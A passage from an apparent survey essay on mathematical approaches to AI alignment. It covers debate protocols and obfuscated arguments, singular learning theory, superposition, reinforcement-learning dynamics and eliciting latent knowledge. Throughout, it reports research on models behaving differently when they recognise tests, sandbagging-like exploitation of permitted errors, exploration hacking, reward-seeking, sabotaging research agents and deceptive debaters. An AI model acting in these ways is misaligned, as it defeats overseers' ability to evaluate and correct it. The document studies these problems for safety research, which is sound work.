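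Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem of resemblance with an old, probably apocryphal story. The US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well. The photographs show all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network has learned to measure brightness.

Statisticians have long handled such cases by reweighting the training data. If 90% of the training photographs show sunshine but only half of the photographs seen in use will, one can count each sunny photograph 0.56 times and each cloudy one five times. *Concrete Problems* explains the limits of reweighting. If cloudy photographs are very rare in training, the result depends on a handful of examples, and if there are none, reweighting cannot help. The method also assumes that the relation between a photograph and its correct label stays the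 same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and, worse for safety, untestable, because checking it would require correct labels from the new setting.

The assumptions can be weaker. In a simple regression, if errors average zero at every input, the best coefficients stay the same even when the inputs change. A method called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows", keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only when they all agree. For an American tank in sunshine, the hypotheses "tank type" and "brightness" would give different answers, so the method would request a label from a person. Under certain conditions, it makes only a limited number of these requests and no critical errors.

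Each relaxation has limitations. KWIK learning needs one of its hypotheses to be correct, and in 2016 efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. A variant that tolerates some false hypotheses may need an exponential number of labels. Enlarging the set of hypotheses doesn't fully solve the problem either. Amodei and colleagues considered using all Turing machines, as Solomonoff did, and observed that a finite amount of data only lets a learner choose among machines up to a certain length, while the true one may be longer.

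The problem is harder still when the data change in response to the system. In Taylor and colleagues' continuation of the tank story, the Soviets learn about the network and start disguising their tanks as American ones, so the statistical guarantees no longer hold. Spammers similarly disguise their messages to get past spam filters.

A language model that recognises a test can undermine it by behaving differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tests how well leading models recognise evaluations, notes that a model may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it realises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

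It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments with mixed results. In some, manipulating a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Others found small effects at most. *SayDo* (2026) tested models in control of simulated robots. Where their reasoning was visible, the models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and in 6% of those where the model kept control of the robot. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But suspicion didn't seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably being tested and that refusing might be the right answer,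 but still carried out the instruction.

The two 2016 agendas help to show whether statistics kept researchers from seeing this problem. None of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* is about a system that conceals its faults from its designers. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI assumed the same technology and used much of the same mathematics, but they wrote that a system aware of a defect in its objective would have a natural incentive to hide it. They also described informed oversight as the problem of supervising systems that are "complex and potentially deceptive". The mathematics evidently didn't prevent researchers from raising the problem. The difference more likely came from the systems each group had in mind, since Amodei and colleagues had chosen to avoid extreme scenarios and MIRI had not.

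Statisticians can also treat a model's recognition of a test as a variable to measure. *SayDo* does this by comparing episodes with and without signs of suspicion. The comparison requires only the model's written reasoning, but a model that recognised a test without writing about it would be put in the wrong group. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 study in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals.

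## Complexity theory: supervising a system stronger than its judge

Learning from human preferences works only while people can tell which of two answers is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for cases where they can't, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who won. The three researchers, all at OpenAI, supported the proposal with complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need. Complexity theory is as abstract as computability theory and uses the same Turing machines, but AI laboratories soon worked on a problem that came from it.

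### What a limited judge can check

Complexity theorists usually treat a problem as manageable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They call the class of such problems P. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes far longer. For example, nobody knows a fast way to decide whether some route through 1,000 cities is shorter than 20,000 kilometres, but adding up the length of a proposed route is easy.

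PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger. One problem in PSPACE is counting the prime numbers up to some 300-digit limit. A program can test each number in turn and keep a running total, which takes little memory but far too much time. An adviser might know the total, but nobody knows how to write a short proof of it that a judge could simply read.

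In an interactive proof, the judge questions an adviser, choosing some questions at random so that a liar can't prepare for them. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any PSPACE question this way, even with a dishonest adviser. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem needs a precise mathematical definition of the task. It fails if some steps require a person's judgement, because nobody has a formula for people's answers. Making a second adviser compete with the first avoids this problem.

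### Debate with perfect play

In the debate game, Alice and Bob each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program H. If H answers questions alone, it can settle those in P. If a single adviser supplies a solution for H to check, it can settle those in NP. With two debaters and one statement each, Alice wins on a question q if

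∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some statement x that convinces H whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a perfectly played debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also split her count between the two halves of the range. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to that half. After at most seven such steps, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a 300-digit limit, the debate would take about 1,000 steps, although counting all the primes directly would take far too long. The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves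 that the number of steps the judge has to look at can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. Their hope for real debates depended on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they considered empirical.

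"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance. The honest program won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies worked. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit, the honest program won on only 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

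These debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the experiment tested whether honesty wins under strong play but not whether training leads to honesty. Their advantage over the judge was more information rather than better reasoning. Irving and colleagues chose this design because most AI systems were still weaker than people, and hiding the image from the judge let them create the gap they wanted to study.

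### An error that neither debater can find

OpenAI later tested debate with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by using ambiguous words and later choosing the most convenient meaning. The researchers found remedies for these tactics, such as letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

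They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could only reply that some step was probably wrong, and a liar could say the same about a correct argument.

A simple illustration uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The liar claims that it has no factors and supports this with two subclaims, that it has none below X and none above X. At least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number, and splitting the range again doesn't help.

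The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the factors. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. A single adviser can already establish those conclusions by submitting a proof to a judge who can toss coins, so most of the theoretical advantage of debate disappears.

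Assuming unlimited computation, which was also MIRI's favourite idealisation, made a method look much more powerful here than it was. Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier, so the assumption did not hide the problem completely. But the experiments showed that ordinary people could exploit the problem in questions that had nothing to do with cryptography.

### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

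Brown-Cohen and colleagues replied in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. One debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other picks a step to dispute, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and under suitable assumptions the number of human judgements stays constant no matter how long the argument is.

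The protocol also allows for disagreement between judges. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%.

But Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument may be infeasibly long even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Debate was originally attractive as a way to avoid that length.

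*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again lets Alice break her argument into subclaims, but Bob no longer has to find the error. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets on whether his estimate is too high or too low.

In a simplified version with one round, suppose Alice makes five subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 80% is too low, she gains 0.2 if a person finds the subclaim true and loses 0.8 if the person finds it false. Her average gain is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. An honest Alice who knew that all five subclaims were true would gain 0.2 on every bet.

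Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates good enough to keep a dishonest Alice from gaining much, without using much more computation than she does. Their bound on his computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can make only a few subclaims at a time.

To be sure of winning, an honest Alice also needs a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, most studies still support it even if a tenth of them turn out to be worthless. A long proof that collapses if any single step fails is much less stable, and the protocol may reject it even though it is correct. Such rejections make the method less useful but not less safe. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers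 from UC Berkeley and UT Austin found the error, corrected it and became co-authors.

### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

Irving later became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In May 2025 its alignment team set out a research agenda built around what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that an AI system will meet some specification if its training has enough resources, such as good human data, time and network capacity. The team thought experiments on current models might be too weak as evidence about much stronger ones, and that fully verifying a neural network might be too hard.

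Such a guarantee is only part of the case that a system is safe. For debate, a developer would have to show that training taught the system to play the game well, that good play means giving correct answers, that the system will behave similarly once deployed, and that being right most of the time is enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies this argument to an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work by producing false results.

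The fourth claim is hard to establish because learning theory typically guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, and treats the errors as random. A sufficiently capable system might choose when to make them. The agenda therefore includes the problem of how to stop a system from exploiting its permitted errors. It also calls for theoretical work on how to weaken the stability requirement and how to define honesty, since debate so far rewards only correctness.

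In the agenda, the team also wrote that when it is hard to tell which problems matter most, people focus on those that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable". They proposed starting with the argument for safety, looking for gaps, and turning them into problems that specialists in existing fields can recognise. This still favours gaps that existing fields can express, but it gives researchers a reason to look for new mathematics when their own doesn't fit. It also makes recruitment easier, and the team thought there were enough problems for ten times as many theorists.

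### Debates between language models

Experiments with language models have given mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether the solutions were correct. The paper compared debate, in which a second copy of the strong model could criticise the solution, with a setup in which the judge heard only the first model's defence of it.

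Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no measurable difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish that these conditions determine whether debate helps.

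Almost all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the theory, one proposal and one criticism correspond only to the formula with a single x and y, and reaching PSPACE depends on long exchanges. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy decays and the exchange falls apart after a few turns. Present experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long debates that the theorem describes.

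Earlier gains from debate may also have come partly from hiding information from the judge. Elasky and colleagues recount that debate tended to help when debaters could quote from a passage the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could see everything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is important because it trained models to debate instead of just prompting them, but it also hid the story under discussion from the judge.

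Replacing human judges with weaker models could be misleading too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, who became more accurate after debates about scientific and technological discoveries. When language models were the judges, the effect of debate ranged from a significant improvement in accuracy to a loss.

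### Biased judges and imperfect training

The theory deals with random human error much better than with systematic error. If 101 people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority even more likely.

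Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, but the 2023 protocol covered only random variation in judgement and left systematic error as an open problem. This looks like the filtering Krugman described in economics. However, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* tries to bring the concern into the theory. One idea from the Institute's team is to assume that people are wrong about some unknown small fraction of questions. The protocol would then report uncertainty if changing those answers could change the result.

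Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied the problem experimentally in *Confirmation Bias*, and argue that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in methods like debate. The risk is especially serious if AI systems do alignment research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that such research includes many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so it could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Irving adds that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

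Training may also fail to reach the equilibria that the theorems describe, in which neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory showing that it would reach one. They imagined that both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One debater could then start lying again and win. A system might also avoid trying out behaviour that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking.

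*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory for this reason. Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, calls debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to change training practice so that the assumptions hold as nearly as possible.

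### Why experimenters took up debate

Complexity theorists had studied competing provers since 1981, so new mathematics can't explain why debate appeared in 2018. The recent change was that programs such as AlphaZero had become extremely good at board games by playing against themselves. Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge.

Debate was also easier to test than MIRI's work on proof-based agents, because it is a training procedure with defined roles and rewards. People, search programs or language models can fill those roles. The theory concerns a gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, which an experimenter can create by using a weaker judge. Researchers had no similar way to test an agent that trusts a cleverer successor because of a proof. Programs like FairBot can run, but nobody trains a neural network by making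 it search for proofs about its opponent.

Working in a laboratory also helped. Irving brought Elizabeth Barnes to OpenAI to run the human experiments, with paid contractors as participants. Christiano's career offers a partial comparison. He had co-written the FairBot paper four years before the debate paper, so his knowledge of logic didn't keep him from work that led to experiments. But by 2018 he had changed employers and expected advanced AI to come from scaling known methods, so we can't use his career to separate the effects of the laboratory, his beliefs and the kind of theory.

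The recent experiments are more informative because Elasky and colleagues ran them outside the large AI companies, using models that those companies had made available. Researchers evidently no longer need a job at one of these companies to test debate, though they still need a debate procedure to test.

The laboratories also took up the experiments more readily than the mathematics. Google DeepMind researchers did much of the work on the newer protocols, but Irving said in 2026 that the leading companies were doing hardly any theory. He also thinks that most experiments since the original human debates have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Theorists have therefore spent years on a problem that experiments revealed in 2020, with little further evidence of how often it arises between AI systems. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives some idea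 of the money now available for such questions outside the companies.

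## Deep learning theory: what training produces inside a network

Reward models and debate both evaluate a system by its outputs, so they can't distinguish two networks that give the same answers in training but would behave differently outside training. Deep learning theorists study which of those networks training will produce and what forms inside it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a small network that, when trained to add numbers as on a clock face, learns to represent them with waves of a few frequencies. Different sets of frequencies work equally well, and the set the network learns varies from one training run to the next. Predicting which set a run will produce is an open problem.

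### Networks too wide to form concepts

The most complete early theory of trained networks applies to those with extremely many units (artificial neurons) in each layer. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced its main tool in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

Suppose a network multiplies each of m hidden units by 1 or −1, adds up the results and divides by √m, which keeps the output at a moderate size before training. If training has to raise the output by 1, each unit needs to move by only 1/√m. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million, while the units' own values are around 1 in size. In a very wide network, the output can therefore change as much as the data require while each unit responds to inputs almost exactly as it did before training. The whole network then behaves like

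f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · Δw

where f₀ is the untrained network, Δw is the change in its weights, and g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which keeps its starting value.

Training now amounts to finding good coefficients for a fixed list of random features. This let theorists prove that gradient descent reaches zero training error and work out which function it would learn. But a unit that responds to a random pattern of pixels at the start of training still responds to that pattern at the end. The network never forms a concept of a coin, a person or a reward, so researchers can't use the theory to study which concepts a network forms or which of them it pursues as a goal.

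The assumption obscured these questions only briefly, because real networks visibly develop new features. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu showed that features can change even in an infinitely wide network if the weights and learning rates are scaled differently. The gap between the theory and real networks had come from a scaling convention rather than from width itself, much as the customs around significance tests mattered more in psychology than the formulas did.

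### How a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions

With singular learning theory, researchers can compare different solutions within one network. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics and set it out in a 2009 book, years before alignment researchers took it up. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right output is always zero. The squared error is proportional to a²b², so the settings with zero error form two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. If a and b each range from −1 to 1, the settings with a²b² below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22, out of a total of 4. A bowl-shaped error, a² + b², is zero only at a single point, and the settings that keep it below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.0003.

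As the permitted error ε gets smaller, this area shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the bowl and 1/2 for the crossing lines. A bowl with d parameters has a λ of d/2. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that its parameters can vary more without pushing the error above ε.

A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all the parameter settings and shifts it towards those that fit the data. The probability it gives to the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F, the free energy, is approximately

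F ≈ nL + λ log n

for n data points and an average loss of L. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A's but a λ that is higher by 10. B's better fit is worth 0.001n, and its complexity costs 10 log n. With 10,000 data points B gains 10 and pays about 92, so the learner prefers A. The gain and the cost are equal at about 117,000 data points, and only above that does the learner prefer B. The switch is abrupt. If we ignore the formula's smaller terms, the odds are nearly 4 million to 1 in favour of A at 100,000 points and about 20 to 1 in favour of B at 120,000.

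*Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have the same loss, the learner favours the one with the lower λ. By the same formula, a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of about n to 1 after n data points, so the simpler solution's advantage grows with the data. Solomonoff induction, by contrast, keeps the odds between two equally good programs fixed as data accumulates.

This lets alignment researchers restate an old worry by asking whether the behaviour they want has a lower λ than some dangerous alternative that looks the same in training. The question bears on arguments about how likely scheming is. To answer it in advance, they would need the λ of solutions that training has not yet found, and nobody knows how to calculate that for a large model.

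### Tracking λ through training

Researchers can estimate λ for an existing network. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They made many small random changes to the parameters, keeping them close to their current values, and measured how much the loss rose. A small rise means a low λ. They divided training into stages at the points where λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the network.

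In the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict each word from the one before it. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three and four words and had begun to use information about position. Between then and step 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The parts of this circuit began to connect before they measurably affected the model's outputs, which is encouraging for efforts to detect dangerous abilities while they are still forming. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth and last stage.

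They also trained a smaller network to work out a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training its λ fell, so the network was becoming simpler by this measure. Meanwhile, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A lower λ therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour under distribution shift.

The experiment shows that λ and the network's abilities change at about the same times, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. The falls in λ are also puzzling, because in the theory's standard examples, which resemble the switch from A to B, λ rises as the loss falls. According to *From Global to Local* (2025), researchers have used λ on language models of up to 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

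Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference, because it would take far too much computation. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) objects that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to favor the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. Gradient descent follows the local slope and may never come near the region with the lowest free energy.

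*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) replies that noise from the random batches used in training can make the parameters wander much as if they were being sampled from a Bayesian learner's probabilities. This holds if the steps are small, the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the noise changes only slowly as the parameters move. But the result describes where the parameters eventually settle, and developers usually stop training long before a large network could have explored its alternatives.

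A more modest use of the theory avoids part of the dispute. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes treating the neighbourhood of the parameters training has reached as part of a Bayesian model. λ then serves as a measurement of the trained network and need not explain how training reached those parameters. *Patterning* adds measurements that link the training data to structures inside the network, with the aim of choosing data that produce a desired structure. Levine still considers it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

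### Concepts as directions

Detecting a change with λ doesn't identify what changed. Identifying it is hard partly because a network seems to represent far more concepts than it has units in a layer. Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks do this through superposition, meaning that they store each concept as a direction in the space of the units' activity and that these directions overlap slightly.

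In Levine's illustration, five concepts fit into two dimensions by pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring concepts are both active, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. Errors of this size are tolerable as long as few concepts are active at once. Higher dimensions have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

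Mathematicians already knew how to recover a few active items from such a mixture if they knew the directions, but nobody knows the directions in a trained network. Researchers therefore use sparse coding, training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activity from a learned list of directions, using as few as possible each time. These directions are often easier to interpret than single units.

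This made it possible to ask whether a network has a concept of, say, deceiving its user, and whether that concept is active while the network answers. Levine recounts that Arditi and colleagues found, in several chat models, a single direction that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

It is less certain that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a network actually uses. The theorems that guarantee a unique list of directions require concepts to occur in sufficiently varied combinations, but real concepts tend to occur together. Nick Cammarata, who worked on the research that helped make superposition prominent, now argues that networks mostly don't use it. Africa (2026) summarises his evidence in *David Africa's Shortform*. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of units seemed to have one main function and only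 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures, while sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing units. Africa calls Cammarata's view a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers have spent years on a problem that came partly from attractive mathematics.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Theorists can sometimes work out in advance what a good predictor must represent. Suppose a machine is permanently in state X or state Y, each equally likely, and prints a 1 with probability 0.8 in X and 0.2 in Y. After one 1, an ideal observer gives X a probability of 0.8, and after two, 0.94. A predictor must track this probability to predict the machine as well as possible.

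With three hidden states, the observer's beliefs correspond to points in a triangle. If the machine switches between states, the beliefs the observer can reach may form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol from a process like this. When they fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, the fractal appeared. In another process, some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones, and the network represented those beliefs differently.

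The alignment question here is whether a system trained only to predict text also contains a model of whatever produced the text, and where in the system that model is. Networks trained on small artificial processes do contain such a model. The test is harder to apply to a large language model because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary writing. The experiment also tests only for beliefs, and networks with the same beliefs could have very different goals.

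### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Goals are more likely to come from reinforcement learning, which most leading models now undergo after training on text. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during this training. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that raise or lower a trait's frequency.

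An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows the kind of reasoning involved. It resembles an equation from evolutionary biology in which a trait's share p of all responses grows at the rate

p(1 − p) × A

where A is the extra reward that responses with the trait earn on average. If A is 0.2, the rate is about 0.002 when p is 1% and 0.05 when p is 50%. A useful trait that starts out rare therefore spreads slowly at first, and a rival habit may take over before it catches up.

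The toy model's main example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. For example, a model might be able to cheat on a programming task but refrain because a grader would probably notice. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves as its designers intended, but not for the reason they would like.

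A habit that suits only one training task is reinforced only on that task, whereas reward-seeking, which involves reasoning about the grader, may help on all of them. If a fixed amount of training is spread over 100 tasks instead of one, each task-specific habit is reinforced a hundredth as much. Reward-seeking can then come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start. *Physics of RL* therefore hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. More varied training greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, so it might reduce that problem while encouraging reward-seeking.

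The toy model relies on assumptions that *Physics of RL* itself describes as strong and unrealistic. For example, it assumes that every response is either reward-seeking or not, and that practice at solving a task in one of these ways does not improve the ability to solve it in the other.

The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and some other authority, such as its users or the law, favored another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The framework itself dates from December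 2026, so outsiders have not had time to test it.

### Ontology identification in a trained network

MIRI's problem of finding diamond inside a Turing machine returned in 2021 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu after founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the paper's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a network called the predictor forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, but the video it forecasts appears to show the diamond still in place.

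An obvious remedy is to train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people can supply correct training answers only for cases they can judge. Those answers fit both a reporter that translates the information inside the predictor and one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the person would be fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered penalties meant to favour the first kind of reporter, such as a penalty on complexity, and for each one described a conceivable case in which training would still favour the second. A prize contest in early 2022 attracted 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem in general.

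The problem has now persisted through two changes of mathematics, since Taylor and colleagues had already restated it for machine learning in 2016. This is good evidence that logic and Turing machines didn't create it. But the mathematics did change what researchers saw as the difficulty. In 2014 the difficulty was that nobody could tell which part of a program represented a carbon atom. By 2021 it was that training data don't single out the right reporter. That is a question about generalisation, and one might try to answer it by asking which reporter has the lower λ.

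The new version also led to experiments. In 2022 Burns and colleagues searched language models for a direction that assigns probabilities adding up to 1 to a statement and its negation, and the direction they found often separated true answers from false ones. A year later Farquhar and colleagues showed that many other features pass the same test. When they randomly added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the method could detect which word was added instead of whether the answer was true.

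ARC then looked for a method that didn't need a translator. If people had an explanation of why the predictor normally expects to see the diamond, they could flag any case where it expected this for some other reason. Proofs are infeasible for a large network, so ARC has been trying to define heuristic explanations. These are based on an estimate that treats the parts of a calculation as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and the estimate is then revised.

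Suppose a network fails catastrophically only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds for 1 input in 100,000. A million random tests would show each condition about ten times, but probably never both at once. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion per input. If researchers show that one condition makes the other 1,000 times more likely, the estimate rises to 1 in 10 million. Researchers can therefore ask how likely a failure is even when it is too rare to appear in testing.

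So far this is mostly theory. Wu and Hilton tested several methods on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), and all of them beat plain random testing. But methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the rare output did better than methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity, which are more like ARC's idea.

Both the reporter and the alarm depend on the system having a model of the world to examine. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that supports this for some agents. For example, a doctor might have to choose between two treatments, one for each form of a disease. If the doctor switches treatments exactly when the chance of the first form passes 60%, an observer can calculate how effective the doctor must believe one treatment is relative to the other. Richens and Everitt proved that the choices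 of an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment reveal an approximate causal model of that environment in this way. The theorem does not establish that the agent stores such a model internally, or that the model's variables would mean anything to a person.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions addresses that last question. He hypothesizes that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is arranged. He and David Lorell made part of this precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and consider two separate runs of 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias is a natural latent because, given the bias, neither run provides further information about the other, and either run is enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if two models make the same predictions,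 and each has a hidden variable with both properties, the variables must translate into each other. The outcome of a single toss is not a natural latent, because the other tosses don't reveal it.

Diamond plausibly qualifies, since one can infer how the rest of a crystal is arranged from any sizeable piece, but it is much less clear that human welfare does. Levine calls the result a "first answer", and experiments are still needed to determine whether the concepts in large trained networks satisfy its conditions.

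### Goals and successors

These theories take the purpose of training as given. The loss in the free-energy formula and the reward in models of reinforcement learning come from outside, as AIXI's reward did. A designer could use such theories to predict whether a network will acquire the chosen goal, but not to choose that goal. Levine leaves what AI ought to do and who decides to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics.

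Most of this work also assumes that people control the training procedure. That assumption fails if a trained system selects its own data, rewrites its own parameters or designs its successor. TsviBT argues in *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024) that alignment researchers never understood this problem, which he calls reflective stability. He says a highly capable mind must have some source of new knowledge, and that this source involves deep changes driven by strong forces that act on everything in the mind. If he is right, a map of a network's concepts could become outdated when people most need it. Research on tiling agents addressed this problem directly, and nothing in deep learning theory has yet replaced that research.

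Levine's survey arranges its open problems by mathematical field so that readers can find their own. Cooperation between programs comes under logic and game theory, learned concepts under algebra, and the outcome of training under analysis and geometry. This is a sensible way to recruit mathematicians, but it encourages them to start with problems they can already state in their own field's terms. Determining whether a trained network could trust its successor, as MIRI wanted its theorem provers to do, would require several of these fields at once.

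## One problem in four formalisms: getting an agent to accept shutdown

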